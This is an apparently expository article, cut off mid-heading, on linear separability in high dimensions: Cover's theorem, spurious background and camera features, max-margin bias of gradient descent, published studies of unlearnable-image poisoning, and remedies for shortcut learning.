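Deng and Jia's conclusion is certain to hold for a training sample if the sample has at most o + 1 photographs and their spurious feature vectors, each with a 1 appended, are linearly independent. The labels and the number of environments then make no difference. Small collections of large photographs, such as Waterbirds or two ImageNet classes, probably meet these conditions when represented as pixels, if the spurious part of the image has several thousand dimensions of its own.

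The conclusion holds for all the backgrounds that an environment could produce if 2n(k + 1) ≤ o + 1 and the flat surfaces containing the clouds are in general position. The number of dimensions that a cloud spans, k, may be far larger than the number of variables. A shadow that moves across a field adds one variable but may add hundreds of dimensions. Bounded clouds can be separable well beyond this limit, depending on their size and position.

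With more than o + 1 photographs, whether a hyperplane can separate the classes depends on the labels. If the labels are unrelated to the scenery, a hyperplane can probably separate the classes up to about 2(o + 1) photographs and almost certainly can't much beyond that. If the scenery differs between the classes, they can remain separable with many more photographs, provided exceptions are absent or rare enough for the remaining dimensions to fit. A large number of dimensions then helps only with the exceptions, and a single background that occurs with both labels makes separation impossible.

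## Separating the training sample and classifying new data

In his 1964 report, Cover counted the labellings that a hyperplane can realise and also asked how many training points are needed before their labels determine the label of a new point.

### When separating hyperplanes disagree

Cover called a new point y ambiguous if one separating hyperplane puts it in the positive class and another puts it in the negative class. The proof of the counting theorem already contains the number of such cases: for homogeneous separation, y can take either label in C(N, d−1) of the C(N, d) separable dichotomies. If all separable dichotomies are equally likely, y is ambiguous with probability

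A(N, d) = C(N, d−1)/C(N, d).

Cover stated the affine version, in which a new point is ambiguous for a fraction C(N, d)/C(N, d+1) of the separable labellings. For three corners of the square, the fraction is 6/8, because six of the eight labellings allow either label for the fourth corner. Given all four corners, a fifth point in general position is ambiguous for 8 of the 14 separable labellings.

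The two counts add up the same binomial coefficients, except that C(N, d) has one more, binom(N−1, d−1). So A is one minus that last term's share of the longer sum. The coefficients binom(N−1, k) are largest near k = (N−1)/2. With fewer than 2d points, the sum runs past this peak, the last term is a negligible share of it for large d, and A approaches 1. With more than 2d points, the sum stops before the peak. Near its end each term is about r times the next one, where

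r = 1/(N/d − 1),

so the whole sum is about the last term times 1 + r + r² + …, or the last term divided by 1 − r. The last term's share is then 1 − r, which leaves A = r.

| Load N/d | Ambiguous new points, d = 100 | Limit for large d |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 100% |
| 3 | 49% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% |

Even with ten training points per dimension, about one new point in nine is ambiguous. Robert Duin's old rule of thumb is to have at least twice as many training objects as features, but ambiguity only begins to fall at that ratio. Reed and Marks mention a common heuristic of at least 3d training points for linear regression. By Cover's count, half of the new points are still ambiguous with 3d training points.

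Labels assigned by coin toss are almost never separable at loads of 3 or more, so the lower rows of the table describe labels that follow a linear rule. The true boundary is then one of the separating hyperplanes, and any other can disagree with it only about ambiguous points. A is therefore an upper limit on the average error rate. However, the calculation gives every separable dichotomy the same weight for convenience, which makes ambiguity less probable than it would be under some other assumptions. For lines through the origin of the plane, Cover's formula gives a probability of 1/N. If the points lie in random directions and a randomly chosen line assigns the labels, the probability is 2/(N + 1), because a random line is more likely to belong to a dichotomy that many lines realise.

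The training points may also span fewer than d dimensions. If they and the new point lie in general position in an r-dimensional subspace, r replaces d, and the probability of ambiguity falls with fewer training points. Häberle and Bölcskei derive an exact probability of ambiguity for more general low-dimensional sets. But a new point outside the subspace spanned by the training points is always ambiguous. Changing the weights in a direction orthogonal to every training point, but not to the new point, can give the new point any score without changing the training scores. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs in 150,528 dimensions. Unless a new photograph is an exact weighted combination of those, a hyperplane can label all 4,795 correctly and classify the new one as either a land bird or a water bird.

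The training data alone do not determine an ambiguous point's label, but ambiguity doesn't measure how often the hyperplane that training finds will be wrong. Suppose two small clusters of 20 points each lie very far apart in 100 dimensions. By Cover's definition, every new point in general position is ambiguous, because some hyperplane that separates the clusters puts it on the wrong side. A hyperplane halfway between the clusters would still label nearly every new member of them correctly. Cover said he had not considered that points of the same category may bunch together, or that a training method may tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap.

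### How small differences add up

The clusters in that example are far apart, but systematic separation does not need a difference anyone could see. Suppose that the mean of every coordinate is higher by δ in one class than in the other, and that each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The sum of all d coordinates then differs by dδ on average between the classes, while its noise has a standard deviation of only σ√d. A threshold halfway between the two means lies dδ/2 from each, so the share of new points on the correct side is

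Φ(δ√d/(2σ)).

If the classes are equally common, no classifier can do better. A shift of 0.01σ gives an accuracy of 50.2% with a single pixel value, 61% with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and 97% with the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels, this shift would be only a tenth of a level.

This calculation assumes that the right weights are known. One way to learn them from photographs is to use the difference between the two class averages as the weights and set the threshold halfway between the averages. With 1,000 training photographs per class, this classifier labels only about 66% of new photographs correctly, because the errors in the averages add up over 150,528 coordinates. With 10,000 per class, it labels about 87% correctly.

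The same classifier makes no errors on the training photographs, even with 1,000 per class. Each training photograph is part of its own class average, so its own noise moves its score toward the correct class. A typical training photograph clears the threshold by about 8.9 standard deviations of the score, compared with 8.7 if the two classes do not differ at all. Training accuracy is 100% in both cases, but accuracy on new photographs is 66% when the classes differ and 50% when they do not.

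Testing on new photographs from the same source therefore reveals chance separation, but it cannot distinguish a spurious feature from an invariant one, because the shift of 0.01σ might come from the animals or from the camera that photographed most of the cows.

Correlated noise can undo much of the accumulation. If every pair of pixels has a correlation of just 0.01, as it might when overall brightness varies a little from picture to picture, the noise they all share does not average out. The best accuracy for the uniform shift falls from 97% to 52%, and more pixels of the same kind would hardly raise it. Correlation that fades with distance lowers the accuracy less. Suppose the pixels form one long row, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours, 0.95² at a distance of two, and so on. About 39 pixels then carry as much information about the shift as one independent pixel, and the accuracy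 is 62%. A longer row would still bring the accuracy as close to 100% as one likes, but sampling the same scene more finely would not, because the correlation between neighbours rises as they move closer together.

All this applies to a shift that is the same at every pixel. If the shift instead alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, smooth noise helps, because subtracting neighbouring pixels cancels most of the noise and keeps the shift. In the row with correlation 0.95, each pixel then gives as much information as 39 pixels with independent noise. Differences in fine detail, which the eye easily overlooks, can therefore be the easiest for a classifier to use.

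### The Feldman–Hájek theorem

Differences between two distributions can add up over infinitely many coordinates until perfect classification is possible. The Feldman–Hájek theorem gives the conditions under which this happens for Gaussian distributions, and shows that any two are either mutually singular or equivalent. If they are singular, some set has probability one under the first distribution and zero under the second, so a perfect classifier exists. If they are equivalent, they agree on which events have probability zero, so no classifier is perfect.

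*Diffusion Generative Models in Infinite Dimensions* (2022) gives the general conditions for equivalence. The two distributions must vary in the same set of directions, the difference between their means must lie in a space that the noise determines, and their covariances must not differ too much in total. For independent coordinates with mean differences δ₁, δ₂, … and the same standard deviations σ₁, σ₂, … in both classes, only the condition on the means matters, and it requires the sum S of the terms (δᵢ/σᵢ)² to be finite. The best accuracy is Φ(√S/2). If δᵢ/σᵢ is a nonzero constant, however small, S is infinite and perfect classification is possible. If δᵢ/σᵢ is 1/i, S is π²/6 and the best accuracy in infinitely many dimensions is 74%.

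Michelucci and Venturini (2026), in *The Infinite-Dimensional Nature of Spectroscopy and Why Models Succeed, Fail, and Mislead*, use the theorem to explain why machine learning classifies spectra so well, which record the intensity of light at about a thousand wavelengths. They write that in infinitely many dimensions even the smallest difference in mean or covariance makes two Gaussian distributions singular. That overstates the theorem, as the 74% example shows. Singularity depends on whether new dimensions keep adding information, and a spectrometer with finer resolution may not add much.

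The perfect classifier also need not be a hyperplane. Michelucci and Venturini compare two kinds of Gaussian noise with the same mean, one with standard deviation 1.0 in every coordinate and the other with 1.1. In two dimensions the lengths of the vectors overlap heavily. In 5,000 dimensions nearly all the lengths are close to 70.7 for the first kind and 77.8 for the second, so a threshold on length separates the two almost without error. No hyperplane is more than about 51% accurate in any number of dimensions, because along every direction the two distributions are bell curves with the same centre and nearly the same width. Cover's theorem applies to hyperplanes and finite samples, while the Feldman–Hájek theorem applies to whole distributions and boundaries of any shape, so neither can replace the other.

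### Simulated spectra and olive oil

Michelucci and Venturini first tested classifiers on simulated data, where they knew exactly how the classes differed. In one experiment, they generated the spectra for both classes in the same way, each with a single peak of fixed width at a random position. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn after training on the rest, four standard classifiers had accuracies between 50% and 54%. The researchers planned to use spectra of 5 to 10,000 points but reported only one accuracy per classifier, apparently for 100 points. The missing results matter little, because when the labels have nothing to do with the spectra, the expected accuracy on held-out data is 50% in any number of dimensions, even where a hyperplane can separate the training data perfectly.

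In another experiment they added noise to the same peaks, using 500 spectra per class. The noise had a mean of 0 in one class and 0.01 in the other. The peaks have a height of 1, so this offset is invisible in a plot. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached nearly 100% accuracy with a few tens of points per spectrum. Logistic regression, a linear method, approached 100% as the number of points increased. A nearest-neighbour method levelled off at 93% to 95%, and a single decision tree at about 80%.

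The offset is tiny compared with the peak, but it equals the noise's standard deviation of 0.01 (δ = σ). If we ignore the peak, the formula gives 69% for one point, 94% for ten and 99.7% for thirty. The experiment confirms that small differences add up, but this one is not very small compared with the noise, so exploiting it takes dozens of dimensions rather than thousands.

They also varied the gap between two standard deviations, using a method that allows curved boundaries and up to 5,000 dimensions in some runs. Accuracy rose with the gap and with the number of dimensions. In runs with up to 500 dimensions and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring points, it kept rising, but more slowly.

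Michelucci and Venturini's real data are fluorescence spectra of Spanish olive oils in three grades: extra virgin, virgin and lampante, the lowest. The task was to tell extra virgin oil from each of the other two. Always guessing "extra virgin" is right 63% of the time against lampante and 60% against virgin oil. A random forest trained on the whole spectra reached 90% and 80%. When they used only 15 to 20 randomly chosen points from the start of the spectrum, where they expected only noise, accuracy still exceeded 85%. With windows of 400 points, it was about 80% everywhere along the spectrum, including the part they describe as chemically empty.

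There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The paper gives the number of oils as 24, but its counts by grade (12, 8 and 7) add up to 27. The baselines of 63% and 60% match 12 oils against 7 and 12 against 8. With 20 oils, 80% accuracy means 16 correct, and a classifier with a 60% chance of getting each oil right would get 16 or more about one time in twenty.

Michelucci and Venturini also do not say how many spectra they took of each oil. They tested by leaving out one item at a time and write that this ensures generalisation to unseen oils. That is true only if they left out all spectra of an oil together. If other spectra of the same oil stayed in the training set, the forest could have classified the spectrum by features specific to that oil instead of features of its grade.

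The supposedly empty region may also contain chemical information. The instrument lights the oil at 395 nanometres, and lampante oil absorbs so much of this light that the scattered peak almost disappears. Michelucci and Venturini removed the range from 380 to 420 nanometres for this reason, but they also report stray light from the lamp elsewhere in the spectrum. Stray light that reaches the region below 380 nanometres could carry information about how strongly the oil absorbs, which depends on its chemistry. If the points are evenly spaced, the first 400 also extend well into a range where Michelucci and Venturini report weak fluorescence from oxidation products.

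One of their controls is weaker evidence than they think, because a random forest ignores the order of its inputs. They applied the same shuffle to the points of every spectrum, which destroys the shape of every peak, and accuracy stayed at 82% and 81%. They took this as evidence that the forest does not use the chemical information in the spectra, but a peak at a given wavelength is just as useful to the forest after this shuffle. When they shuffled each spectrum differently, accuracy fell to about 60%. They attribute the fall to the loss of correlations between points, but this shuffle also destroys any difference in average intensity at a given wavelength.

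The simulations are therefore better evidence than the oils. Still, it is good advice to mix the classes during measurement, test on instruments and sessions absent from the training data, and check whether a model can classify from regions that should contain no signal. An instrument or a session is an environment in the sense used for photographs, and leaving one out of training can expose a systematic but spurious difference that ordinary cross-validation misses.

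### Traces of cameras and compression in images

Photographs carry similar traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. They chose the processing for each training image at random, for example one of six levels of JPEG compression, so that it was unrelated to what the picture showed. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the encoder's output.

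On ImageNet test images, the encoders trained to match pictures with text could exceed 80% accuracy in identifying compression, sharpening and resizing. Guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. The interpolation method used in resizing was harder to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. The separation is systematic, because it holds on new images. These results do not directly test the formula for small shifts, since the classifier used the output of a non-linear network, not pixels.

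To study camera traces, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with records of the camera and its settings. People may photograph different things with different cameras, so the researchers masked the central 95% of each picture. They also ensured that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets, the kind of precaution that the olive-oil study does not document. Every encoder trained on pictures and text identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This is far from perfect separation, but the classifier could use only a thin border of each picture.

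Ramos and colleagues also tested whether such traces interfere with object recognition. They labelled each test image by a vote among the most similar training images. When the processing varied at random across the training images, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with uniform processing. But when the processing was linked to the label, so that images of the wrong classes shared the test image's processing and those of the right class did not, accuracy fell markedly for some encoders, most of all with JPEG compression.

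The same happened with real cameras. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and had the encoders find the matching picture. One encoder was almost always right when the competing pictures came from a different type of camera than the query, but its accuracy fell below 85% when they came from the same type.

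Encoders trained on images alone, with heavy random distortions, were the least affected. Ramos and colleagues suspected the distortions were the reason, so they trained an image-and-text model with and without them. The version trained with distortions retained less information about how the images had been processed.

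## Which separating hyperplane a trained classifier finds

If one hyperplane separates a training sample, infinitely many others do too, because tilting it slightly leaves every point on the same side as before. By Deng and Jia's theorem, one of these hyperplanes is based on the background, but the training method determines which one the classifier learns. The usual method, gradient descent, tends towards the largest-margin hyperplane, the one farthest from its nearest training point.

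### Why gradient descent favours the largest margin

Gradient descent starts from some weights w and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers a loss fastest. In classification this is usually the logistic loss. With labels y of 1 and −1, a training point x adds log(1 + e^(−m)) to the loss, where m = y(w·x) is positive if the point is on the correct side of the hyperplane. For large m this term is close to e^(−m).

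If w separates the sample, 2w also separates it, with a lower loss. No finite weights minimise the loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. This growth alone doesn't change any prediction, because the class depends only on the sign of the score. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that, for small enough steps and any starting weights, the direction of w converges to that of the largest-margin hyperplane through the origin.

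Each step adds to w a sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient roughly proportional to e^(−m). If the nearest point has m = 10 and another, twice as far from the hyperplane, has m = 20, the nearest point's coefficient is e^10, or about 22,000, times as large. Once w has doubled in length, the ratio is about 485 million. In the end only the nearest points, called support vectors, affect the direction of w, and w becomes a sum of them, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative coefficient. A separating hyperplane has the largest margin exactly when its weights have this form.

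The direction of w converges very slowly. After t steps, the length of w is proportional to log t and the error in its direction typically shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights in late training as continuing to grow while their direction rotates slowly towards the largest margin.

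The result depends on the loss and the method. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended it to a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of m, and showed that it fails for losses with heavier tails. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, tends towards a different hyperplane. They add that appending a 1 to every point biases gradient descent towards a small offset, so it does not find exactly the largest-margin affine hyperplane. The theorem covers linear classifiers, including one trained on fixed features from a network, but not the training of a whole non-linear network.

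### The margin that chance provides

Gardner's formula, which gave the number of balls that a hyperplane can separate, also gives the margin for a known number of points. If the labels are random and the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest margin κ in high dimensions satisfies

d/N = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of κ. The margin is 0 at the separating capacity N = 2d, about 0.47 at N = d, and about 1.03 at N = d/2. These are small distances. In 10,000 dimensions the points lie about 100 units from the origin, yet with 10,000 points the best hyperplane passes within half a unit of many of them.

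In the lecture slides *Binary Classification*, Coolen (2021) derives the formula from the volume of the set of weight vectors that keep every point at least κ from the hyperplane. As N grows, this volume shrinks exponentially, and the remaining vectors become increasingly alike. The formula gives the load at which they coincide. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which assumes that two limits can be taken in either order.

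When there are far fewer points than dimensions, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If X is the matrix with one training point per row, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y is the shortest weight vector that gives every point a score equal to its label. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this vector to show that such data are separable. For Gaussian points its squared length is about N/(d − N), so every point lies about √(d/N − 1) from the hyperplane. At N = d/2 this distance is 1, just below Gardner's 1.03. At N = d it is 0, because every score must equal its label exactly, whereas a largest-margin hyperplane may leave some points further away than others.

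With enough dimensions, the two hyperplanes are identical. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2022), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, proved that every training point is then a support vector with high probability. They cite a later result by Ardeshir and colleagues that the transition occurs at about 2N log N dimensions for N standard Gaussian points. For the 4,795 photographs in Waterbirds, that is about 81,000 dimensions. Each image has 150,528 dimensions, but correlations between pixels make the effective number smaller.

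### Chance and systematic features in one solution

Now add one systematic coordinate to these d noise coordinates, equal to B for one class and −B for the other. By itself it gives a margin of B. Let a weight vector of length 1 put cos θ on this coordinate and sin θ on the best direction in the noise. The smallest distance is then

B cos θ + κ sin θ,

which is largest when tan θ = κ/B, where it equals √(B² + κ²). The largest-margin hyperplane therefore uses both, in the proportion B to κ.

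On a new photograph, the systematic coordinate still contributes B cos θ, but the noise contributes a random number with standard deviation sin θ. The share of new photographs on the correct side is Φ(B²/κ). For B = 1 this gives:

| Load N/d | Chance margin κ | Combined margin | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.11 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.44 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 63% |
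| 0.032 (as in Waterbirds) | 5.5 | 5.6 | 57% |

The systematic coordinate alone would classify every new photograph correctly, but the classifier does worse as noise dimensions are added because it gives them more of the weight. The training margin does not reveal this problem, since at a load of 0.1 it is 3.16, close to the 3.00 that random labels alone would give. At loads of 2 or more, any weight on the noise reduces the margin, so the largest-margin hyperplane puts no weight on the noise.

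The same geometry applies to an invariant feature, here the animal, and a spurious one, the background. If the animal coordinate is ±a and the background coordinate is ±b, and both match every training label, their weights are in the ratio a to b and their contributions to the score are in the ratio a² to b². In an environment that reverses the background, the classifier is right only if a is greater than b. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves this for any number of shortcuts, which are spurious features that a classifier uses. The squares of the matching features count for the correct label, and those of the reversed features count against it.

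This is why the largest-margin hyperplane still classifies correctly after the reversal in Deng and Jia's counterexample, where the animal signal is stronger. In their synthetic cow and camel images, by contrast, the background signal is 100 times as large as the animal signal, so it contributes about 10,000 times as much to the score.

### Memorising the exceptions

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) considers data with one animal coordinate and one background coordinate, where each animal usually appears on one background but occasionally on the other. Any weight on the background raises the scores of the ordinary examples and lowers those of the exceptions by the same amount. The margin depends on the lowest score, so the largest-margin hyperplane ignores the background, however rare the exceptions are. This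 leaves open why trained classifiers use backgrounds even when exceptions exist.

Nagarajan and colleagues represented handwritten digits by many random features and computed the shortest weights that separate two classes with every score at least 1 in size. These weights grew longer as the sample grew, which is one reason a trained classifier may rely on the background. It can fit the whole sample with shorter weights by using the background for most examples and the other features only for the few exceptions, where the background doesn't match the label. Let r be the length of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the length needed to fit the whole sample, both without the background. For a background of ±1, they prove that its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the background changes a score by at least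 1.6, enough to misclassify a training example at the margin. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

A worked example shows how this can happen in photographs. Take 1,000 photographs, 50 of them exceptions, with an animal coordinate of ±5, a background coordinate of ±10 and 100,000 coordinates of independent noise with standard deviation 1. There are so many dimensions that every photograph is a support vector, so we can scale the weights to give each a score of 1 in favour of its label. The largest-margin solution makes up this score roughly as follows:

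| Contribution | Ordinary photographs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Background | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Memorised noise | 0.48 | 1.26 |
| Total in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected total for a new photograph | 0.52 | −0.26 |

On new photographs, the noise contributes a random number with a standard deviation of only about 0.05. So although the classifier made no errors in training, it gets almost every new ordinary photograph right and almost every new exception wrong. If we keep only 50 of the ordinary photographs, the background gets practically no weight, and accuracy is about 79% for both groups.

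Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues observed this pattern in real images in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They trained linear classifiers on random features computed from the Waterbirds photographs, and gave rare combinations of bird and background extra weight in the loss. With 90 features, the test error in the worst group was 26.6%. With enough features to fit every training image, it was at least 42.4%, although the average error fell. For networks trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for those with no training errors.

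In synthetic data, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise or made all the groups equally large, and either change stopped larger models from doing worse on the rare groups. Discarding most of the majority examples also helped, but giving the rare examples extra weight did not help large models. The largest-margin theorem may explain why the extra weight didn't help. Multiplying a point's loss by a constant does not move the point, so the largest-margin hyperplane stays the same.

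Slow convergence is another reason a classifier keeps using the background. In the first steps of gradient descent, a background that matches a share p of the labels gains weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that even where the largest-margin hyperplane ignores the background, the background's influence fades only like 1/log t with training time t, and more slowly for larger p. To test this on neural networks, they copied the majority images until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying leaves every margin unchanged, but the networks relied more on the spurious feature than after training on balanced data.

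### Images altered to mislead training

Some people add spurious features to images so that nobody can train a useful network on them. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied alterations of this kind that are too faint to see. They subtracted the original CIFAR-10 images from the altered ones and trained linear classifiers on the differences. For five kinds of alteration, training accuracy was between 91.5% and 100%, compared with 49.9% on the original images. CIFAR-10 has far too many images for a linear classifier to separate them by chance, so this separation is systematic.

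Yu and colleagues then made separable alterations from scratch. They drew a few random numbers for each image, clustered by class, and spread each number over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A standard network trained on the altered images classified 13.5% of clean test images correctly, down from 94.7%. The changes averaged about 6 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, which over 3,072 values gives a distance of about 330 levels. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that with enough dimensions, some alterations of this kind make the altered images linearly separable, not just the alterations.

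One of Yu and colleagues' experiments counts against their claim that linear separability is sufficient for such an attack. When they drew a separate number for every pixel instead of every patch, test accuracy stayed high, so the attack failed. The random cropping and flipping used in training probably moved the fine patterns out of line with the weights that would have detected them.

Linear separability is also not necessary, because a non-linear network can use patterns that no hyperplane can separate. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the linear test on alterations that follow an autoregressive pattern, in which each pixel value depends on its neighbours. A linear classifier reached only 39.6% training accuracy on these alterations, compared with 53.9% on clean images. A network trained on the altered images still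 performed at chance level on clean test images.

A network with low test accuracy can still have learned useful features of the objects. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept a network's features fixed and retrained only its last, linear layer on 5,000 clean images. For one type of alteration, accuracy rose to 70%, compared with 36% for a network with random features. The hyperplane in the original last layer had made poor use of the learned features.

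### Regularisation and the choice of optimiser

Regularisation usually means adding a penalty, λ times the squared length of the weights, to the loss. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculate its effect on a linear model that predicts a numerical label. The label depends only on the core features, such as the object in the foreground, but the background is correlated with them. They measure reliance on the background by replacing the foreground with an unrelated one and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

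Without a penalty, and with at least as many examples as coordinates, this reliance is zero on average. Least squares then recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from label noise. As the penalty increases, the reliance first rises and then falls back towards zero, because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1 and each core coordinate has a correlation α with one background coordinate. Bombari and Mondelli's general formula then reduces to

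reliance = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²),

where τ is an effective penalty that depends on λ, the number of examples and the correlations. For α = 0.9, the reliance is 0 at τ = 0, peaks at 0.28 when τ is 0.44, and falls to 0.07 at τ = 10.

Having more coordinates than examples has the same effect as a penalty. In this special case, if there are twice as many coordinates as examples, τ tends to √(1 − α²) as λ shrinks to zero, which is the value where the reliance peaks. Bombari and Mondelli find a similar equivalence for models with many random non-linear features. They also prove that the λ with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies where the reliance is positive and still increasing with λ. Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data therefore leaves some reliance on the background.

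Which separating hyperplane a classifier finds also depends on the optimiser. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser for large neural networks. Each input is a matrix that contains a signal shared by its class and a random pattern of its own, called a shortcut. Shortcuts help only to memorise the training labels, some of which are wrong. When the shortcut dimension is at least the number of examples, the training sample is almost surely separable.

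A matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser, sets every nonzero strength in each update to 1. If the shortcuts share a direction, their sum is a single pattern, and the update gives it no more strength than any one pattern of the signal. If they point in many directions, their sum contains about as many patterns as there are examples, and the update gives each one strength 1.

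One simulation used 100 examples, 100,000 shortcut dimensions and 45% wrong labels. When the shortcuts shared a direction, spectral gradient descent classified new data almost perfectly, while ordinary gradient descent stayed close to chance. When the shortcuts were spread out, ordinary gradient descent did much better. In both cases, both methods fitted every training label after the first step, so separability cannot explain the difference.

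### What the remedies change

More varied data can remove separability. If an engineer replaces K shortcuts in each of N training photographs with random ones, Alavi uses Wendel's theorem to calculate the probability that a hyperplane could still fit the labels with those K shortcuts alone. This probability is P(N, K), or about 1% for five shortcuts and 20 photographs. Once the shortcuts can no longer fit the sample, their weight in the largest-margin solution is exactly zero, provided the animal and any remaining shortcuts match every label. Alavi suggests using at least 4K photographs, so a background with 10,000 usable coordinates would require at least 40,000 photographs with random backgrounds. With fewer, the classifier may still memorise the photographs.

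Randomising one shortcut leaves the others in place. Alavi trained a network on pictures of birds in which both the background and a watermark usually matched the label. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when the backgrounds were randomised, and to 98.2% when the watermarks were randomised too. But randomising only the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, because the background no longer compensated for it.

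Faulty edits can do more damage. If an edit turns a cow into a camel but keeps the label "cow", the animal coordinate counts for the label in one photograph and against it in another. When a remaining shortcut matches every label, one such photograph can reduce the animal's weight in the largest-margin solution to zero. In a simulation with 1,000 points, a single faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to 0 after 873 steps of gradient descent. Penalizing the weights made training more tolerant of such errors.

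Reducing the number of dimensions removes chance separation but not systematic separation, which may need only a single coordinate. Sagawa and colleagues' small model had 90 features for 4,795 photographs, or 53 photographs per dimension, and could not memorise the exceptions. To remove systematic separation, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues train a linear classifier on the altered images and project the directions it uses out of the data. This works against alterations that are the same for every image in a class, though it would also delete any useful information in those directions.

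Regularisation changes only the choice of hyperplane, because the training points stay where they are. Its effect depends on the rest of the loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty helped the worst-performing group in large models when they also gave rare groups extra weight. Memorising the exceptions then increases the penalty, while ignoring them increases the weighted loss. Bombari and Mondelli found that a moderate penalty increased reliance on the background when no group had extra weight.

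Early stopping also changes only which separating hyperplane training finds. Braun and colleagues show that one step of spectral gradient descent can fit all the training labels and classify new data better than the solution it reaches later. When the background matches most labels, early stopping may instead make the classifier worse on new data, because gradient descent learns to use the background in the first steps and takes a long time to unlearn it.

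If a remedy makes the whole sample inseparable, the logistic loss generally has a finite minimum. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) explains that gradient descent then converges to a single finite solution, whereas on separable data only the direction of the weights converges. In the inseparable case, the size of a feature matters much less than its reliability. Alavi shows that, with unlimited data and features that are independent given the label, a two-valued feature that matches the label with probability p contributes log(p/(1 − p)) to the score. An animal feature that is right 99% of the time contributes 4.6 and a background feature that is right 95% of the time contributes 2.9, even if the background signal is a hundred times as large.

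Even when the data are not linearly separable, a classifier can rely more on a spurious feature than on the invariant one. In coloured MNIST, the colour predicts the training labels more reliably than the digit. If we treat each as a two-valued feature, the colour contributes 1.7 to the score and the digit 1.1, so the classifier follows the colour whenever the two disagree.

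## Separation in the activations of a trained network

Cover's count also holds for curved boundaries. In his 1964 report, Cover considered a fixed list of d measurements, φ₁(x) to φ_d(x), made on every pattern x. A weighted sum of these measurements is positive on one side of a surface and negative on the other. If every d of the N patterns have linearly independent lists of measurements, such surfaces can realise exactly C(N, d) dichotomies. The proof carries over unchanged because a surface that is curved in the space of patterns is a hyperplane through the origin in the space of measurements.

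For the corners of the square, the measurements 1, x₁ and x₂ give straight lines and 14 dichotomies. Adding the product x₁x₂ raises the count to C(4, 4) = 16. The score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ is then positive for the two positive XOR corners and negative for the other two. Adding x₁² + x₂² instead allows circles as well as lines, but the count stays at 14. At every corner x₁² + x₂² equals x₁ + x₂, so the new measurement adds nothing. (The four corners lie on a common circle, which violates general position for circles.)

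Including products of coordinates greatly increases the number of measurements. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, a general quadratic surface has 4,723,201 coefficients. If the 50,000 training images are labeled at random, a hyperplane can practically never separate them, but a quadratic surface always can, provided the images' lists of measurements are linearly independent. Cover's result about ambiguous points also applies: with so many more measurements than images, quadratic surfaces that fit the training labels can give almost any new image either label.

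Kernel methods, such as support vector machines, fit surfaces like these without explicitly computing the measurements. Textbooks on these methods often use "Cover's theorem" for a looser statement, that a nonlinear map into many dimensions makes a problem more likely to be linearly separable. Levin uses this idea to explain generative AI. For random labels, the limit on linear separation is still about two points per measurement. How the measurements arise also matters, and a neural network learns them during training.

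### When training shapes the measurements

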